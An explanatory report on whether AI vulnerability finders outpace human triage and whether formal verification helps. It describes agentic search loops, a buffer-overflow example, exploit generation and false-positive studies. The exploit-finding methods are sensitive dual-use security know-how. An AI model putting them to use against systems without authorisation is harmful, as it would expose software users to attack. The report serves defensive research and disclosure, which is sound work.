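# Can AI find software vulnerabilities faster than people can review them, and is formal verification a lasting answer?

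## The argument, and the terms needed to follow it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property of a program, for instance by reading private data. Finding one in well-tested code used to take a specialist a lot of time. The CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, says people without expertise can now find real vulnerabilities with little effort by using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It says they can just as easily produce convincing reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist.

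A person has to read each vulnerability report. Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. The people who accept reports and release fixes for this code, called maintainers, often do so in their spare time. A growing number of researchers and companies think that finding and repairing flaws one at a time cannot keep up. They propose formal verification instead, which means proving mathematically that important code does not contain certain kinds of flaw. The technique is decades old, but for most of that time it was too expensive for ordinary software.

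### One flaw, from finding to installed update

Take a program that displays pictures. Its file format lets a photographer attach a comment, and a number stored just before the comment gives its length. The programmer has set aside 256 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold the text:

```
char comment[256];             // room for 256 bytes
int n = read_length(file);     // the comment's length, according to the file
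read_bytes(file, comment, n);  // copies n bytes, whatever n is
```

In an ordinary picture n might be 40, and nothing goes wrong. But whoever makes the file chooses n. If they set it to 4,000 and put 4,000 bytes after it, the program writes 3,744 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever was stored next to it in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers length fields that don't match the data they describe. Its real-world examples include a PDF viewer and Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read memory that could include private cryptographic keys.

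An overflow usually crashes the program, but a skilled attacker can sometimes choose the surplus bytes so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. The doctored picture is then an exploit, an input that makes use of the vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE-805*, the entry on reads and writes with a wrong length, describes this as a common use of such flaws. Languages such as Java block the overflow automatically. They provide memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. C and C++, in which much basic software is written, leave checking for overflows to the programmer.

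A sound repair rejects any file where n is negative or greater than 256. If the program checks only the upper limit, a file where n is −1 passes, and C's copying functions, which cannot take a negative size, treat −1 as an enormous number. One of MITRE's examples contains this mistake.

The flaw first appears as a finding, which is an unconfirmed claim by a person or a tool that a particular piece of code is vulnerable. A careful finder checks the claim before passing it on. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

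The report goes to the maintainer in private because attackers gain from knowing about a flaw while users have no remedy for it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) gives this reason for coordinating who learns what and when. If the maintainer does not answer, or if several suppliers share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, can step in.

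The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the finding is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. The maintainer has to check whether a hostile file can reach the faulty line, since another part of the viewer may already reject long comments. A model may also have copied the faulty function into a small program and crashed that instead of the viewer. The CNCF has seen this often enough to warn about it. It therefore asks finders for a proof of concept, a working demonstration against the real software, and tells them to expect slow handling without one.

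Even a real overflow may not be a vulnerability. If the viewer only opened files it wrote itself, the missing check would be an ordinary bug, because no outsider could choose n. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. So triage depends on knowing whom the program is supposed to guard against. Projects increasingly write this down in a document called a threat model.

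Once the maintainer accepts the finding, the repair may take minutes. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing each issue takes hours to days and says the fix itself is usually quick. He bases this on his experience maintaining curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. After the repair, the maintainer tests the patch and releases a new version, and the reporter confirms that the fix works.

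The flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign CVE numbers, and the one whose remit best fits the flaw, often the software's supplier, has the first right to assign its number. A small project without that authority can ask MITRE, which assigns numbers as a last resort. Whoever assigns the number must publish the entry within 72 hours of disclosing the number. A CVE can exist before any fix does, and fifty programs that use the same faulty image-processing library share one CVE. CVE totals therefore count publicly disclosed flaws, and are a poor guide to how many findings were reported or how many computers remain exposed.

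Someone still has to install the update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this person the "deployer", who could be a company's system administrator or the owner of a laptop. When the flaw is in a shared library, every program that includes the library may need its own new release first. The viewer's users stay exposed to the doctored picture until the update is installed, so a delay at any step leaves them exposed for longer.

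### Ways of finding flaws, and of excluding them

An audit is an expert review of code for vulnerabilities. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the auditors at SRLabs describe starting by hand, so that reviewers understand what the system should do, and using AI late in the process to check for anything they missed. A human reader can notice that a rule about who may approve a payment is wrong, an error that would not cause a crash. But reading is slow, and a reviewer rarely has time to consider every possible input.

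Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer would alter thousands of valid pictures until one contained an oversized n and crashed the viewer. Fuzzing can only expose bugs in code that its inputs reach, and someone must still trace the crash back to the mistake.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical tool traces data from where outsiders supply it (the picture file) to where it can do damage (the copy into the buffer). MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against overflows like the viewer's, but notes that the tools generally ignore how people run the program, so users struggle to tell which warnings matter.

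Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that code satisfies a stated property for every input the statement covers. That statement is called the specification. For the viewer, it might be that no picture file can make the program write outside the 256 bytes.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for moving from searching to proving runs as follows.

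1. AI makes finding vulnerabilities fast and cheap.
2. Every finding, true or false, needs human judgement.
3. The supply of that judgement grows slowly.
4. The stock of findable flaws is large and constantly renewed.
5. Attackers have the same tools.

So searching and patching falls behind.

6. A checked proof excludes a class of flaw without anyone reviewing flaws one by one.
7. AI can write such proofs at falling cost.

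So formal verification is a lasting answer.

If r reports arrive each week and each takes h hours to judge, a team with c hours a week falls behind whenever r × h is greater than c. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten reports arrive each week, each takes six hours, and three volunteers can spare eight hours apiece. The team has 24 hours for 60 hours of work, so the backlog grows by six reports a week. Under premise 1, r rises; under premise 2, h does not fall sharply; and under premise 3, c stays roughly constant. Premise 2 is probably the most open to challenge, since a machine that could triage reports reliably would bring h close to zero. Better reports do not necessarily reduce h. Stenberg finds that higher-quality reports take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

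Without premise 4, the trouble would be temporary. AI would exhaust a small stock of old flaws, r would drop again, and maintainers would struggle for only a year or two. "Constantly renewed" matters as much as "large" because programmers, increasingly with AI, keep writing code with new mistakes.

Premise 5 is needed to show that delay is dangerous, because an unread report would do no harm if no attacker could find the flaw it describes. Defenders already had little time. According to the security firm Mandiant, cited in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to 7 days in 2025. AI can hardly explain the whole fall, since much of the period came before models were good at this work.

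Premise 6 matters because reviewers handle findings one flaw at a time, while a single proof about the viewer's buffer rules out the oversized n, the negative n and any variant nobody has thought of. Premise 7 depends on a difference between false findings and false proofs. A false finding can take up a maintainer's afternoon, but a false proof wastes some computer time because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann, a computer scientist who expects verification to become mainstream, also expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since someone must still decide whether the property the machine proved is the one users care about. The argument works only if that is a much smaller job than judging findings one by one.

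### Who holds each half

Many of those who say that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people can review them handle the reports themselves. The CNCF post, whose contributors include engineers from Google and Microsoft, describes projects already completely blocked at triage. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that triage had always been among the hardest parts of the work and that AI scanners had made it worse. The AI company Anthropic, which has sent maintainers thousands of findings, calls itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Hiring may not solve the problem, since half of the respondents to a survey by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, summarised by Help Net Security, said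 that more staff would not fix their backlog.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* contains nearly the whole chain, including both halves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues in a few sentences that standard defences fail and proof is therefore needed, and it supports premise 7 with proofs of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who co-founded the start-up &Truth, told Metz in *Cyber Defence* that the methods behind AI's recent results in mathematics can also verify software. Most of these advocates have a commercial interest. Galois and &Truth work on verification and Anthropic sells the models, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely but not to discard it. SRLabs also has a commercial interest, because it sells audits.

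Many people accept premises 1 and 5 but not the final conclusion. The auditors at zkSecurity want formal verification as one layer alongside testing and manual review. In an Inc. Russia article, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, described spending millions of dollars on formal verification and then finding more defects by testing. In the same article, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warned that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

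### Three questions that often run together

At least for a given project, we can tell whether reviewers are falling behind by measuring their workload: the number of reports received, the hours each report takes, and the number of reports still waiting to be triaged.

Users could become more or less safe whatever the size of the review backlog. A maintainer might clear every report promptly while users leave the update uninstalled for a year, or a thousand findings might sit unread because they concern code that attackers ignore. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, argues that almost none of the vulnerabilities from Anthropic's programme are being exploited. SRLabs similarly objects to headline totals because a finding reduces risk only after a maintainer has accepted it, a fixed version has shipped and the people downstream have adopted it. Counts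 of findings are therefore mostly irrelevant to whether users are less safe, which is better judged from evidence about attacks.

Whether proof would help depends on which flaws attackers use and which properties someone has proved. Proof could be useful even if reviewers kept pace, since Kleppmann wants it mainly so that people don't have to read AI-written code at all. It could also miss the flaw that matters. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic's researchers found a conflict between two settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One setting required clients to identify themselves with certificates, and the other, which was meant only to delay that check, disabled it. A proof that the program never writes outside its buffers would not have ruled out that flaw. To rule it out, someone would have had to think of proving that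 no combination of settings lets a client skip the check.

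## How AI systems find vulnerabilities, and how fast

Premise 1 is that AI makes finding vulnerabilities fast and cheap. The evidence from 2026 is strong for memory errors like the picture viewer's overflow. It is more mixed for flaws that break a rule without crashing anything, though recent models are much better at finding these too.

### The search loop

The AI systems that find vulnerabilities are agents, meaning language models that can run programs and act on the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. They then gave the agent a one-paragraph instruction, essentially to find a vulnerability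 in the program.

Most files in a large project are harmless, so the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. Splitting the work by file lets many agents run at once and makes it less likely that they all report the same bug.

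Each agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that nothing checks a certain length. It runs the program to test this, sometimes with a debugger, and revises or drops the hypothesis if it doesn't hold. The agent finishes by either stating that it found no bug or submitting a report with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. Another copy of the model then judges whether the report is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the same cycle of testing and revising, after the company tried the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model writes code meant to trigger the suspected bug, compiles it and runs it. If nothing happens, it examines the failure and tries again.

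The loop works best on memory errors because a machine can confirm them. AddressSanitizer reports when a running program accesses memory it should not, so the agent can confirm a bug without human help. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason most of their published examples are memory errors. Another is that operating systems and browsers are largely written in C and C++.

### An overflow that fuzzing would probably miss

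Fuzzers look for crashes too, and they have run on the best-known open-source projects for years. A language model can also reason about which inputs to try. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues give the example of a flaw that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The maintainers have since fixed it.

GIF files use a compression method called LZW. As it compresses an image, LZW builds a table of the sequences in the data so that it can replace repeats with short codes. CGIF's code relied on the compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. But the table has a fixed size, and when it fills up, LZW adds a "clear" code to the output. With an unusual image, the output can then be larger than the original, and CGIF writes the excess past the end of the buffer.

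Modern fuzzers mostly follow coverage, which means they keep any input that reaches new code and make variations on it. This helps little with the CGIF flaw, which appears only after a very specific sequence of operations. Tests could exercise every line and branch of CGIF and still miss it, and a fuzzer would get no sign that it was getting closer. The model identified the flaw from how LZW works, then built an image to prove it.

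Other finds needed less theory. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither revealed a vulnerability. It then searched the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for a C function that joins pieces of text without checking their length. It found a risky use that fuzzers seldom reach because many conditions have to hold first. Human auditors know both methods, but they can't try them on hundreds of projects at once.

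### From 500 flaws to 129,000

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it had used the model to find more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic gave the model the current version of each project, along with ordinary debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions for using them. The model sorted the crashes and removed duplicates. Anthropic's researchers, later joined by outside researchers, checked the flaws by hand.

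Mythos Preview came two months later. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached the lowest step in 150 to 175 cases and the second in about 100, and each reached the third only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the lowest two steps and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Because the targets and the number of attempts stayed the same, this comparison shows the change between models better than headline totals, which also rise when a company searches more code.

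The newer model also required less expertise to use. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that secure the most critical software access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

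In October, the broadcaster CNA reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had found another 5,500 between April and October. About 33,000 of the October total were of high or critical severity, roughly three times the May figure of 10,000, which counted only flaws of those severities.

The figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities comes from a survey of Anthropic's partners. Only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an average of nearly 4,000 flaws each. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, since many partners are missing from the count. That may be right, but if organisations with more flaws to report were more likely to respond, scaling up from their totals would give too high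 an estimate. The partners counted flaws in their own systems, so outsiders can't check the totals, and they may not have agreed on what counts as one vulnerability.

Nor is the ability confined to Anthropic's best model. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same set-up and they found a fair number of the same bugs, though they tended to stop before showing that anyone could exploit them. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. (It is easier to find a flaw again once someone has published it.)

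Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability in Stenberg's project, curl, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement around the model had been mainly marketing. But curl had already been checked for months with AI tools from five other suppliers, which had led to the removal of two or three hundred bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. Stenberg thinks AI tools are far better at finding mistakes than older code analysers. His complaint was about one model's reputation, so it is weak evidence against premise 1.

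### What a search costs

Anthropic has published costs for two searches with Mythos Preview. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, cost about $10,000. They found several important vulnerabilities in addition to a 16-year-old one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed.

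The OpenBSD search cost a few hundred dollars per finding. Findings that deserve a response are rarer, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of one at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be a severe flaw. That would pay for perhaps a few days of a specialist's work. These prices are for software that experts had already searched hard, and neglected code is probably cheaper to search. The figures appear to cover only the computing, not the cost of having people check the results.

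### The CVE catalogue in 2026

If finding flaws has become this cheap, the public catalogue ought to show it. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 28,312 CVEs published in 2023, 39,718 in 2024 and 47,801 in 2025. By 5 December 2026 the year's total had reached 109,348, having passed 100,000 in November. The monthly figures show when the change came:

| Month | CVEs published in 2025 | CVEs published in 2026 |
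|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, predicted early in 2026 that the year's total would be close to 60,000 vulnerabilities. It gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, as Computer Weekly reported. By mid-year FIRST had raised its forecast to about 66,000, and the actual count passed that in September.

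Some of the increase has nothing to do with AI searching code. According to FIRST's mid-year forecast, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old records. There is also more software every year, and many open-source projects are getting serious scrutiny for the first time. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing their backlogs.

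Cataloguing rules also affect CVE totals. The Linux kernel team, which maintains the core of the operating system, gives CVE numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, because "any bug could be a security bug". This made it the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025, according to *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026). But the policy began in 2024 and inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025 too, so it does little to explain why 2026 is so different.

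Software companies' own updates are better evidence of AI's role, because adding old records to a catalogue does not produce new fixes. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 in the same update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. An update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update the year before. Google staff had reported 401 of the 433, and Chrome's director of engineering credited advances in AI models and the company's investment in using them.

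It is harder to say how much of the total is due to AI. VulnCheck could tie only 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. That is about 3% of the CVEs in Epoch AI's count for those months. Yet Josh Bressers, who also works at VulnCheck, attributes most of the year's flood to AI. Both could be true, since finders often don't say which tools they used.

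A rough calculation gives a figure closer to Bressers's. The catalogue grew by 20% in 2025. Another 20% would have brought 2026 to about 57,500 entries, but by early December the total was already some 52,000 higher. Nearly half of the year's CVEs are therefore above the old trend. AI probably accounts for most of that excess, though the calculation can't separate AI's effect from that of the extra cataloguing.

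The catalogue includes very little of what the Glasswing partners reported. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The partners reported 129,000 flaws, more than all the CVEs worldwide for 2026. A company that repairs its own internal systems need not publish anything, and one that fixes a product may credit its own staff. Other flaws stay private until a patch is ready. The survey and the catalogue mostly count different things, so it would be a mistake to add their totals together or to use the smaller one to debunk the larger.

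Growth may now be slowing, as November's count was only about 1% above October's. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. But one flat month is weak evidence. FIRST warns that a dip in published CVEs often means people were on holiday or off sick, so a plateau could also mean that the people processing reports cannot handle any more.

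### Flaws that do not crash

A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without any outward sign. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) gives an example from the database SQLite, where a faulty change made the expression "0 OR 2" return 2 instead of 1, SQLite's value for "true". The program ran normally and touched no forbidden memory, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed the mistake. Detecting it requires knowing that OR should return only 0 or 1, the kind of rule programmers call an invariant.

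Anthropic tested how well its models find logic bugs in a December 2026 study, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The study used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model the unrepaired code and counted a bug as rediscovered if the model submitted an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. Each method got three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers scored each run only after it ended. They assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning, but with that many tries a model could occasionally succeed by luck.

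They compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions, much as in the search loop above.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code obeys its rules, and a step that fails points to a bug. No proof checker is involved, so this is not formal verification.
- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer search.
- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, the model directs an engine that treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead down each path through the code.

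In the "blind" trials the model had only the source code and had to work out the invariant for itself. In the "informed" trials the researchers also told it the invariant. With Claude Mythos 5, the methods rediscovered this many of the 21 bugs:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 found by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

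Knowing the rule helps so much because the model then only has to look for an input that breaks it. Without the rule, the model has to work out what the program is supposed to do, and the code is unreliable evidence of that because it contains the mistake. In the SQLite example, the model would first have to suspect that 2 was a wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers likewise say the remaining difficulty is forming the hypothesis from source code alone.

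But the informed trials were easier than real work with a written specification would be. A database has a great many rules, and the researchers gave the model the one they knew the code broke, which told it where to look as well as what to look for. The rise from 8 to 21 therefore probably overstates how much a project would gain by writing down all its rules and giving them to a model.

Models can also propose rules themselves. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers rules a piece of code should follow, then tests the code against them on many generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python data packages. Inferred rules can be wrong, however, and the team did extensive manual checking before reporting anything.

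Newer models did much better in Anthropic's blind code review, which tested nine models on 21 publicly known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement could be memory, because newer models may have read about the bugs in training. The researchers therefore asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember made-up bugs about as often as real ones. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed after that.

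So the score of 15 should be adjusted down. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Nine bugs is a small sample, and a model that can't recall a bug when asked might still be helped by something in its training data. Even so, the improvement appears in the cases where memory is the least likely explanation.

The same runs found 316 other bugs in these old versions of the software, with a language model checking the findings. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

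Memorization is even less of a worry with flaws that nobody had disclosed, which the researchers looked for in a separate round. Code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could let it run unverified firmware, and another in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small add-on programs are safe to run inside the kernel. They also exposed several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a language that programmers choose largely for its memory safety. In one case, the compiler accepted a program written entirely in "safe" Rust that read memory it had already freed.

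## How many AI findings are false

Premise 2 is that every finding, true or false, needs human judgement. The more findings are false, the more of that judgement is wasted, and the published share of false findings from AI tools ranges from about 1% to 100%. The tools differ a great deal, and so do the standards people use to judge their findings. A security firm may count a flaw as a real vulnerability when the maintainer who receives the report considers it "just a bug".

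### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are real vulnerabilities. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that the tool flags. Most of a tool's findings can be false even when its false-positive rate is very low, because programs contain far more sound code than vulnerable code.

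Suppose a program consists of 10,000 functions (blocks of code that each do one job), and 20 of them are vulnerable. A tool flags 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. The table shows what happens if it also flags 2% or 0.1% of the 9,980 sound functions, assuming each finding takes a reviewer four hours.

| | 2% of sound functions flagged | 0.1% of sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 18 | 18 |
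| False findings | about 200 | about 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 64% |
| Reviewer hours | 872 | 112 |
| Hours per real vulnerability | 48 | 6 |

If the tool wrongly flags 2% of sound functions, eleven out of every twelve findings are false, and one reviewer would need about five months of full-time work to check all the findings. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the reviewer could confirm the same 18 vulnerabilities in less than three weeks.

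Four person-hours per report is plausible for a careful project. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg estimates that each report to curl takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total.

Precision also depends on how many vulnerabilities the code contains. If the better tool searched a program with only two vulnerable functions and found both, it would still flag about ten sound ones, and its precision would drop from 64% to 17% even though the tool was no worse. A project that has already fixed most of its flaws should therefore expect a larger share of false findings.

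Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains, so researchers can measure recall only against flaws that someone has already found. They can measure precision on any program by checking the findings.

### Eleven tools on 24 projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did that checking for eleven tools in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. The study first appeared in January 2026, and a later revision covers newer models. Five of the tools are specialised detectors, which use a language model for particular steps in a fixed procedure. Two are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which decide what to read and which commands to run. The other four are conventional static analysers, which use no language model.

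The researchers ran the tools on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. They looked for eight kinds of flaw, among them memory leaks, use of memory after the program has freed it, and commands injected by an attacker. They took up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, 6,442 in all. Codex inspected the code behind each warning and labelled the warning real or false. The researchers checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% correct.

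Of the 6,442 warnings, 5,896 were false. That is a precision of 8.5%, almost the same as in the worse case above. But the total mostly reflects the tools that warn most often, and one specialised detector, IRIS, produced over a third of the false warnings. The researchers also give a false discovery rate for each tool, which is the share of its warnings that were false (100% minus precision). These are the rates with the newest model they tried in each tool:

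| Tool | Type | False in C and C++ | False in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General agent | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | General agent | 74% | 82% |
| IRIS | Specialised detector | – | 79% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised detector | 95% | – |
| KNighter | Specialised detector | 96% | – |
| INFERROI | Specialised detector | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised detector | – | 100% |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 86% | 77% |
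| Clang Static Analyzer | Static analyser | 86% | – |
| SpotBugs | Static analyser | – | 86% |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 100% | 93% |

Codex produced only 44 warnings across all 24 projects, and 35 of them were real. Claude Code produced 131, of which 28 were real. At four hours a warning, a reviewer would spend about 5 hours per real flaw with Codex and 19 with Claude Code. The researchers attribute the gap to the amount of work each tool did. Codex ran about 32 commands per warning and Claude Code about 21, and Claude Code often reported suspicious code before fully checking it. Each Claude Code warning cost $1.77 in computing, so nearly all the expense of a false one is the reviewer's time.

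Being cautious has a price. On a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, Codex found 62% and Claude Code 72%.

Codex did best in a test that it also graded, which is an obvious problem. The hand checks make this less worrying than it sounds. For each tool and repository, the researchers checked up to five warnings that Codex had labelled real and up to five that it had labelled false. Codex issued so few warnings of its own that these checks should have covered most of them. Still, its 9% false-warning rate for C and C++ is based on only 22 warnings, two of which were false.

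Many of the false warnings came from reading too little of the program. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could return early without releasing some memory, but its caller released that memory. In Vim, one detector assumed that the program would call a Windows function right after its counterpart for another operating system, though no working copy of Vim contains both. The most common mistake, which caused 63% of the false warnings, was treating harmless code as dangerous.

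The specialised detectors in the study originally used GPT-4, o3-mini or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the researchers reran them with GPT-5.4. IRIS's false discovery rate fell from 98% to 79%, but RepoAudit and KNighter got worse and the other two hardly changed. Codex also used GPT-5.4, so the set-up around a model can matter more than the model. Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6, which did far worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. The study did not include Mythos Preview, so its results are out of date for the best systems, though many projects probably still receive reports from weaker ones.

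### Why a crash is good evidence

Anyone who tried to trigger the supposed flaws in Linux and Vim would have failed. Anthropic's search loop requires this test, and AddressSanitizer can detect whether the test causes a memory error.

The tool is built into common compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The compiler adds a check to the program's memory accesses and leaves forbidden zones around each buffer. If the program touches one of these zones, it stops and prints where in the code this happened. The picture viewer, given the doctored picture with a length of 4,000, would stop as soon as it tried to copy the comment into its 256-byte buffer.

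This works because the rule is the same everywhere. No program should write past the end of a buffer, so the tool doesn't need to know what the program is for. Google, which runs a free fuzzing service for open-source projects called OSS-Fuzz, says the service's findings are almost never false, while scanners that rely only on AI agents often produce many false positives. (Google was announcing an AI repair tool that builds on OSS-Fuzz, so the comparison suited it.)

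There is no such universal rule about who may approve a payment or read a file. A demonstration of a suspected flaw in these permissions shows what the program does, but a person still has to decide whether the program should allow it.

### Anthropic's 94%

Anthropic reports far higher precision than Li and colleagues found. It had six outside security firms try to reproduce its models' findings and decide which were real. By late May 2026 they had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. If the later total includes the earlier one, the firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed after May.

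A smaller sample from October gave similar results. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of Anthropic's OSS Scanner. This free service scans open-source projects and sends maintainers the results without human review, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 findings met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. So 99% were real and 88% met the criteria for disclosure.

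Some maintainers agree that the quality is high. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that early AI reports had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. Engineers can verify a report especially quickly when it comes with a working exploit.

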